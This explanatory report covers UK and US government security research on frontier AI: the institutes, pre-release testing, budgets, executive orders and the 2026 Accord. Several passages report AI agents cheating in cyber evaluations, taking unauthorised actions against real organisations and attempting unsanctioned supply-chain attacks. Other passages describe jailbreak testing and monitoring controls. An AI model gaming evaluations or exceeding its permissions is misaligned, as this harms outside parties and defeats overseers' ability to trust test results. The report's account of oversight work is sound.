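# Government security research on frontier AI and its relation to innovation policy

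## What governments mean by security research on frontier AI

Government security research on frontier AI is work by public bodies to find out how the most capable AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The United Kingdom founded the first institute for this work in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. Their scientists test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before release, to see whether the models could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, or might escape human control. The same governments also want a large domestic AI industry and wide use of its products, and in both the UK and the US, a single government department has overseen the testing and much of the promotion. People inside and outside government disagree about whether the testing helps the promotion of AI, hinders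 it or has little to do with it.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of companies make, so a model that qualified in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. American policy also has a narrower category. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (cited in Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter*, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense but fall outside this category, and the public cannot check where the threshold is.

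### Research, regulation and promotion

The US Department of Commerce conducts security research on AI, regulates the AI industry and promotes it. Its testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does security research by examining models to learn whether they have dangerous abilities. Regulation sets rules that companies must obey, such as the temporary export restrictions that the department imposed in June 2026. These affected Anthropic and followed a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Innovation policy covers whatever a government does to build up its AI industry and spread the use of AI, from funding and data centres to procurement, training and light rules. As part of this work, the department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March 2026 to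 help American companies sell AI abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* reports that by July the centre was also connecting those companies with federal agencies as possible customers.

Government bodies that do security research on frontier AI also do some work on trade and economics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI, sets out the centre's mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Besides testing, the centre's duties include the trade aims of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists no trade aims among its tasks, but it occasionally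 studies economic questions. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how far AI models raise workers' productivity.

The difference between research and regulation matters most when the researchers find something bad. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim installs and trusts.) AISI could not have ordered OpenAI to keep the model off the market. It works with developers through voluntary collaborations, and it can advise the company and ministers and publish its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the American road-safety agency runs cars into walls with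 dummies inside, shares the data with the public, and then prescribes national standards. An AI institute tests models and sometimes publishes the results, but it does not prescribe standards.

### "Safety" and "security"

Engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Governments have not kept to that usage. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote that "security" referred to serious risks with security implications, and he named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on freedom of speech or on bias, which other programmes in his department would address. Kyle also warned that risks might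 come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control and autonomy among its research areas. In Britain, then, whether a risk counts as a "security" risk depends more on how serious the harm is than on what causes it.

The American version focuses more on national rivalry. Under its mandate, CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and also examines adversary countries' AI systems for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour. The list does not mention loss of human control, but "such as" leaves room for it, and the centre has since published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

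The tasks these bodies list are a better guide to their work than their names. NIST's consortium of outside companies and universities dropped "safety" from its name too, in May 2026. Yet one of its six new task groups will work on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The British institute gave up work on bias when it adopted the word "security".

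### What happens in a test before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak protections before the public can use it. It starts with an agreement under which the developer voluntarily grants access, which it can in principle withdraw at will. In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones.

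The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. If they were left in place and the model refused a task, testers would not learn whether it could have done the task, and a criminal who found a way past the refusals would find out before the government did.

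The cyber security tasks range from "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model has to break into a deliberately weak program and retrieve hidden text, to cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks where it must carry out a long series of steps as a real intruder would. For weapons, a more informative measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. A model that recites a great deal of biology may provide little uplift if all of it is in textbooks.

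Test results depend partly on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which is known as elicitation. Testers give the model software tools, vary the instructions and allow repeated attempts. Many evaluations cap the computing that an agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own, step by step) may use on a problem. When the AI Security Institute raised those caps in 2026, both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress changed. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore holds only for the level of effort the testers made. Testers also have to read the record of what the model did, because a high score may be the result of cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

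Testers can also attack a model's safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get the model to give help it should refuse. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

After an evaluation, government scientists share their findings with the developer, which decides what to fix. CAISI wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements". Specialists from other American agencies may take part and give feedback, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and most readers will never see many of the results. The evaluations do not ordinarily end in a pass or a fail. A test needs a standard to measure against if it is to count as assurance, which is evidence offered to others that a system meets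 a stated standard.

### The institutions from 2023 to 2026

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at its Bletchley Park summit. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it in NIST. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before release. In April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, and in May, at a second summit in Seoul, leaders agreed to link the institutes of ten countries and the European Union in an international network. By the end of the year the British and American institutes had published evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

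The names then began to change. Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (date inferred from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He presented the change as freeing innovators from regulation. By February 2026 the international network had also dropped "safety" from its name, and it now meets as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

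The latest American renaming is harder to date. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that agencies must write "Super Intelligence" on their websites and in their reports. By 12 October a Reuters dispatch, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was using the name CAISSI. The change therefore became public between those dates, almost certainly because of the order. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies only machines that outthink people, the usual sense of "superintelligence". The duties NIST lists today are nearly word for word those in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary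 of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the previous name.

The centre's leadership has changed more than its mandate. One director lasted a few days in April 2026, and his successor lasted about three months. An acting director, who also heads NIST, has been in charge since. ABC News reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Britain also spends much more than the United States on its institute. The AI Security Institute reports "£66m in funding per financial year", while an opinion column in Mint mentions both that sum and £240 million that the institute received from the government in 2025. The larger figure is probably a settlement for several years, since it would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The American budget supports this reading. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated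 Press puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which is close to £66 million and far below £240 million.

| Body | Host ministry | Latest annual budget | Tests models itself? | Can compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About £66 million | Yes | No |
| US: CAISSI | Department of Commerce, through NIST | $10 million | Yes | No |
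| EU: AI Office | European Commission | No reliable separate figure | It may, or it may appoint outside experts | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through an agency | No reliable figure | Mainly test methods and joint exercises | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | About C$10 million (C$50 million over five years) | Partly, through public research bodies | No |
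| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No annual figure; A$29.9 million at its founding | Testing is part of its brief | No |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | None; a network of research institutions | No reliable figure | Its members do | No, but the internet regulator can require a security assessment |

The British institute's own page places it in the science department, but it appears to have moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2026. The budgets for Canada and Australia are the amounts their governments first announced. The European Union differs from the others in the last column because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses. The AI Office is therefore a regulator that can also do research,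 while the British and American bodies are research organisations that need companies' consent.

These arrangements came under strain in 2026. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyber attacks. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. Over the summer AI agents reached real systems. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of those cases involved an outside party. The co-founder has a product to sell, but he names specific victims, including the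 AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the Medicare portal of Services Australia, and forms belonging to the US State Department. Agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its test environment, and in October published an inquiry into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

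## Security research as a route to public trust and growth

The British government argues that security research helps the economy as well as protecting the public. The argument rests on four claims: research finds dangerous weaknesses in AI systems and helps developers reduce them; the public and businesses become more confident in AI when they learn of this; this confidence leads them to use AI more; and wider use makes the economy grow. If all four are true, economic growth is itself a reason to fund the AI Security Institute.

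A hospital or insurance company considering an AI system cannot test it for hidden dangers, and it has reason to doubt the developer, who wants the sale. A public research institute with early access to the models and nothing to sell can do the checking for everyone. No single customer would pay for this, since all the others would benefit for free. Because the institute does research and does not make rules, companies lose little by cooperating with it, so the government can offer protection without slowing its AI industry.

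### From the Action Plan to the new name

The growth half of the argument came first, in January 2025, when the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to devise it. In his foreword, Kyle warned that Britain, the world's third largest AI market, risked falling behind the United States and China. He wanted the country to lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety". Starmer (2025) launched the plan in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He spoke of a chance to "turbocharge growth" and gave examples ranging from stroke diagnosis to finding potholes. He expected "teething problems" but did not want them to distract from the potential.

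A month later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute and tied it to this programme. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, argued that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", and that the resulting growth would put money in people's pockets. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit".

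Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", although the same release excluded bias and freedom of speech from it. Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much on either subject. Kyle took that position in Parliament, where he wrote that the staff had always had these priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security "from the start". However, the institute did gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

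The institute's decision to leave out bias fits poorly with the aim of raising public confidence. Testing whether AI could help someone make biological weapons does not reassure a person who distrusts AI because it might unfairly reject their job application. The department's Fairness Innovation Challenge does cover bias, but the subjects the institute studies may not be the ones that worry people most.

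The February release also announced an agreement between Anthropic and the government's new Sovereign AI unit, which supports the growth of AI in Britain. They planned to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government was therefore partnering with a company whose models it tests, and it announced this alongside a tougher message on security. This fits ministers' view that protection and growth depend on each other.

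### The official case for each claim

The most concrete official evidence that research reduces risks came in December 2025, when the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited work with developers to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used".

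The figure shows that attacking some models took more work than before. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the institute's findings rather than the companies' own efforts. The release also states that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, and two months later the institute described its automated method for breaking the best-defended systems.

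The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) makes the link to public confidence most plainly. It says that the government publishes tested evidence to "build trust", and that the institute's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". Proof of that commitment does not show that the technology is safe, and some findings in the December report might make a careful reader more worried. AI systems were helping non-experts with laboratory work they could not previously do, and the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

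Ministers linked public confidence to adoption in March 2025, when the institute opened a £5 million grant scheme for outside researchers. The announcement from the science and technology department (DSIT), *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, says that tackling the risks would raise public trust and so remove barriers to adopting AI. Narayan went further in February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft pledged support for the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. In DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said Britain had built strong safety foundations and so could now start to realise the benefits.

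Narayan's claim is missing a step, because few office workers who hesitate to use a chatbot are likely to have heard of alignment research. The research could still affect them indirectly by making products go wrong less often, but that would take years, and people might never connect the improvement with the institute.

Ministers have also said that loosening rules will produce trust. In October 2025 they proposed AI Growth Labs, in which companies could test products under supervision with some regulations temporarily relaxed. DSIT's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* also claims in its full title that the scheme would "drive growth and public trust". Supervised trials might well do that. But if ministers expect trust to follow both from studying the dangers of AI and from relaxing the rules on it, their claims are weak evidence that either will produce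 it.

These announcements offer the least argument for the last claim, that adoption brings growth, and none includes an estimate of how much growth the extra adoption would bring. In 2026 the government set up an AI Economics Institute to study how AI affects productivity, growth, jobs and living standards, so it evidently regards the matter as unsettled.

The security institute's leaders rarely make the economic argument. In the releases of February and March 2025, Hogarth spoke only of understanding and reducing serious risks, while the ministers quoted with him spoke of growth and adoption. In December, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, described its job as cutting through speculation "with rigorous science". The scientists vouch for the first of the four claims, and politicians make the other three.

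### Protection as a condition of growth

In his statement to Parliament, Kyle described the government's plan for a large AI industry and then wrote, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents." This makes safety a condition of growth, so a minister who accepts it never has to say how much growth the country should give up for safety.

Kyle's claim is weaker than the one in the press release ten days earlier. He told Parliament that growth cannot happen unless someone deals with the risks. According to the release, the institute "will ensure" that confidence and uptake rise. Kyle could be right and the release wrong, because people might refuse to use unsafe AI but still not use safe AI if it costs too much or they have no use for it.

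Treating protection as a condition also leaves open how much is enough. Suppose the institute found that a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that the developer needed six months to fix this. For those six months, the country would have to choose between using the model and being safe from it. A government could argue, perhaps rightly, that a disaster would do more economic harm than the delay, but by weighing the two it would be admitting that there is a trade-off.

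By autumn 2026 ministers were appealing less to trust and more to resilience. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that Britain will gain economically from AI only if its essential services and companies can withstand cyber attacks, biological threats and new dangers that AI creates. The Budget document combined the two ideas, saying that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure" (quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments*, 2026).

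The argument from resilience is stronger, because it holds even if the public has never heard of the research. An office that has to switch off its systems loses money whatever its customers think of AI. Ministers had a recent example of such a shutdown. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the Treasury announced its plans and said that security spending would also give investors and innovators confidence to build in Britain.

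### The autumn 2026 package

The announcement of 24 October set out the AI measures in the first Budget of the new Chancellor, John Healey, which followed four days later. After the Budget, the trade association techUK published its own list of the measures in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The two lists match on security but differ on some other measures.

| Measure | HM Treasury, before the Budget | techUK, after the Budget |
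|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | £120m |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | £60m |
| **Security, total** | **£415m** | **£415m** |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | £60m |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60m | £80m |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | £18–20m |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | £30m |
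| AI Economics Institute | £23m | £23m |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | £15m |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | Not listed | £60m |
| **Whole package (sum of the items)** | **£621m** | **£701–703m** |
| **Security's share** | **67%** | **59%** |

techUK is probably right about the procurement scheme, at least for the final version. According to Professional Security, the Budget gave the Sovereign AI unit £140 million, which matches techUK's £60 million for the fund plus £80 million for procurement. Neither list shows the Budget's £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, or its £154 million for cyber defences. The £154 million may include the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. Depending on the overlap, security makes up between about three fifths and a little over two thirds of the package.

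Only £120 million of the £415 million in security money, the AI Security Institute's share, clearly pays for research on frontier models. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British networks, and £25 million of its budget will go to a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators. The biosecurity laboratory will apply AI to detecting biological threats, and the vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. In these projects the state is buying and using AI rather than researching frontier models. Healey could fairly say that the same spending protects the country and supports its industry, but then the two-thirds figure is a poor measure of how the government ranks the two aims.

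The package also adds to earlier spending. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the new money adds half as much again. Security dominates the autumn package but not British spending on AI as a whole. The 2025 review also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, for scientists at all British universities. In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor, announced a £500 million AI fund, as AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reports. These two commitments total up to £1.25 billion, nearly twice the combined £655 million for the institute's earlier settlement and the new security measures.

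OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which would let it use their models without paying. That is up to twice the £100 million of public money for the laboratory. The Treasury called the offer "a vote of confidence" in British leadership on AI talent and biological threats, and it shows that a security project can attract AI companies to Britain. But if the companies value the credits at their usual prices, providing them may cost much less than £200 million, and when the credits run out the laboratory will have to pay or change its methods. In the same announcement, Narayan said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Both companies are American, and the AI Security Institute tests both companies' models.

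The industry's main complaint was about the cost of adopting AI. In a March 2026 survey for techUK by the research company Public First, firms of all sizes put high upfront costs among the top barriers to adoption. According to techUK, none of the £128 million for wider adoption reduces those costs. If cost holds businesses back more than distrust does, a package with most of its money in security will do little for adoption.

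### Burnham's search for a balance

Healey told the House of Commons that he wanted "a British way to seize opportunities and guard against the risks", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has sought a similar balance between developing AI and keeping it safe. At the Labour Party conference he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code that would capture the benefits of AI while being "clear-eyed about its risks". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Narayan said at the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

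In September, officials nonetheless threatened to legislate for transparency and told AI companies that Britain expected full visibility of new models, according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. This departs from the original argument, in which companies cooperate because it is little burden to them.

The balance became harder to maintain on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham said he did not mean that "all is doom". He described the aim as "how we maximise the benefit while closing down the risks", according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with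 Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness from developers about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* includes in the last principle the aim that the public "can be confident AI is a force for good". Public confidence therefore remains a goal of the policy, but the institute's letter weakens the claim on which the rest depends. The institute also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Its research had found a risk but no reliable way to reduce it. If the institute is right, keeping AI under control may require developers to slow down, which is not among Burnham's four principles.

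The letter also made it harder for ministers to present the institute's work as reassuring. In February Narayan had named trust as one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption. On 2 December he advised people in Britain to open a second bank account in case of cyber attacks, "to add a bit of resilience", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

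## Security research as support for national leadership in AI

British ministers defend security research mainly on the grounds that it might increase public confidence. The Trump administration's case for it is based on competition with China. It holds that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and that government testing is worthwhile if it protects Americans without causing their companies to lose the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who became the president's "AI czar" in October 2026, said, "The risk of not being first is high." Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying his remarks to the Wall Street Journal, adds that he thought coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from adversaries, while coming first would make them easier to deal with.

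Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example of what he could mean. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners so that they could fix their systems first. If a Chinese company had built such a model before Anthropic, American banks and power companies might have learned of the flaws from attacks. On this view, a lead gives defenders time to prepare, and a rule that eliminates the lead also weakens security.

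The administration and its allies also distrust open-ended safety rules. An official who can hold back a model until it is "safe" can decide what "safe" means, and because AI models produce speech, the definition may come to include the political opinions they express. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who wanted Congress to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China or restricting Americans' free expression". Broad rules may also favour large incumbents, which can most easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, though large themselves, make a version of this argument on behalf of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports their view that early limits on models would leave the market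 to a few closed developers.

This leaves the government with a narrow job. It tests American models for demonstrable dangers and foreign models for hidden flaws, and the companies decide what to release. This research also helps the United States compete, because the government can use it to measure how far ahead American models are, and the findings may discourage customers from using a rival's products.

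### The statements of 2025

Trump began by ordering officials, on 23 January 2025, to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts. When Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute that June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His statement gives no example of the censorship. The institute had no power to make rules, so his complaint fits the Biden administration's policy better.

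The duties the Commerce Department gave the centre in the same statement closely follow the narrow design. The centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, which could spare developers from dealing with several agencies. Besides testing models, it would study the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". A finding that Chinese models were catching up would matter to the White House even if those models were harmless.

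The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025. The Arms Control Association quotes its claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and says the White House then believed that a hands-off policy gave the best chance of winning. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats victory as a national security imperative as well as an economic one. If winning is a matter of security, a test that delays an American model must reveal a danger greater than that of losing ground to China to justify the delay. Nobody in the administration has explained how to compare the two dangers.

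The race argument also does little to address dangers that begin at home. A lead over China did not stop American companies' agents from entering other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The country with the most capable models will usually encounter such failures first, and its lead helps only if someone uses the extra time to prevent them.

### The quarrel before the order

Mythos divided the administration. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS reports that technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted.

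Officials then drafted an order, and the White House invited AI executives to a signing on 21 May but called it off after a night of lobbying. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former AI czar David Sacks among those who lobbied Trump, and says Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said afterwards that the order "could've been a blocker" (quoted by the Hoover Institution).

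The draft already described the scheme as voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so Hassett's idea had been rejected before the lobbying began. The remaining dispute was mostly over how long the government could have a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30. A law-firm briefing published by Mondaq (2026) interprets the limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

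CSIS saw a second dispute in the text over which agencies should lead. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on new models. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, although its testing centre already had agreements with the main developers. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also has a consulting role, which CSIS took as a sign that political judgement might count for more than technical knowledge.

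### How the order works

The text, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full, sets up the following procedure:

1. The lead agencies devise classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
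3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. If the model passes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

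A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The order also does not specify what happens if the tests find a serious danger. The Brennan Center observes that, on paper, a developer could release the model despite the government's concerns. The tests cover only cyber abilities. Biological and chemical risks, which Lutnick had listed alongside cyber security a year earlier, remain under the older agreements between developers and the Commerce Department.

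The order changed little for the major developers. CSIS judged that it largely extended the developers' existing testing agreements to more agencies. The companies had also been choosing early users on their own, and the order gives officials a part in those choices. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq.

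Other sections show more clearly how security and leadership could support each other. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and distribute the repairs. Homeland Security must help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These measures give dangerous abilities to defenders early and punish their misuse, while leaving developers free to build. This approach could work well for software flaws, which defenders can repair. It would do much less against AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the human body can't be patched as software can.

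The agencies finished the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later, but have not published it. 高 reports that it covers only closed models, and that officials told the companies they would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight ones. This suits the wish to promote American open models but leaves a security gap, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June.

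### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's incidents, the administration asked companies to do more but still did not require it by law. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved. The controls cover biological, chemical and cyber security threats, and companies must also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

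The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories also say that each company must develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". This is close to the British argument, except that the companies would now supply the reassurance. Under the Accord, a company hires its own examiner, whereas government scientists examine models under the June order. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

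Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said it would coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World". The task force's three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, although Hindustan Times says the work may run longer if necessary.

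The report will cover the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would go beyond anything in the June order or the Accord. Officials still expect industry to do most of the risk management. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

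At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", a risk that Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks did not mention but that the summer's incidents had since demonstrated. David Sacks, an opponent of stricter review who had helped to stop the May order, co-chairs the council and will help to oversee the study. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

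On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and set dates for the Accord. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how its controls would monitor alignment. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start a month before the minimum standards are in place. The White House announced no penalty for a company that misses a date.

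### Who gets early access, and who can refuse

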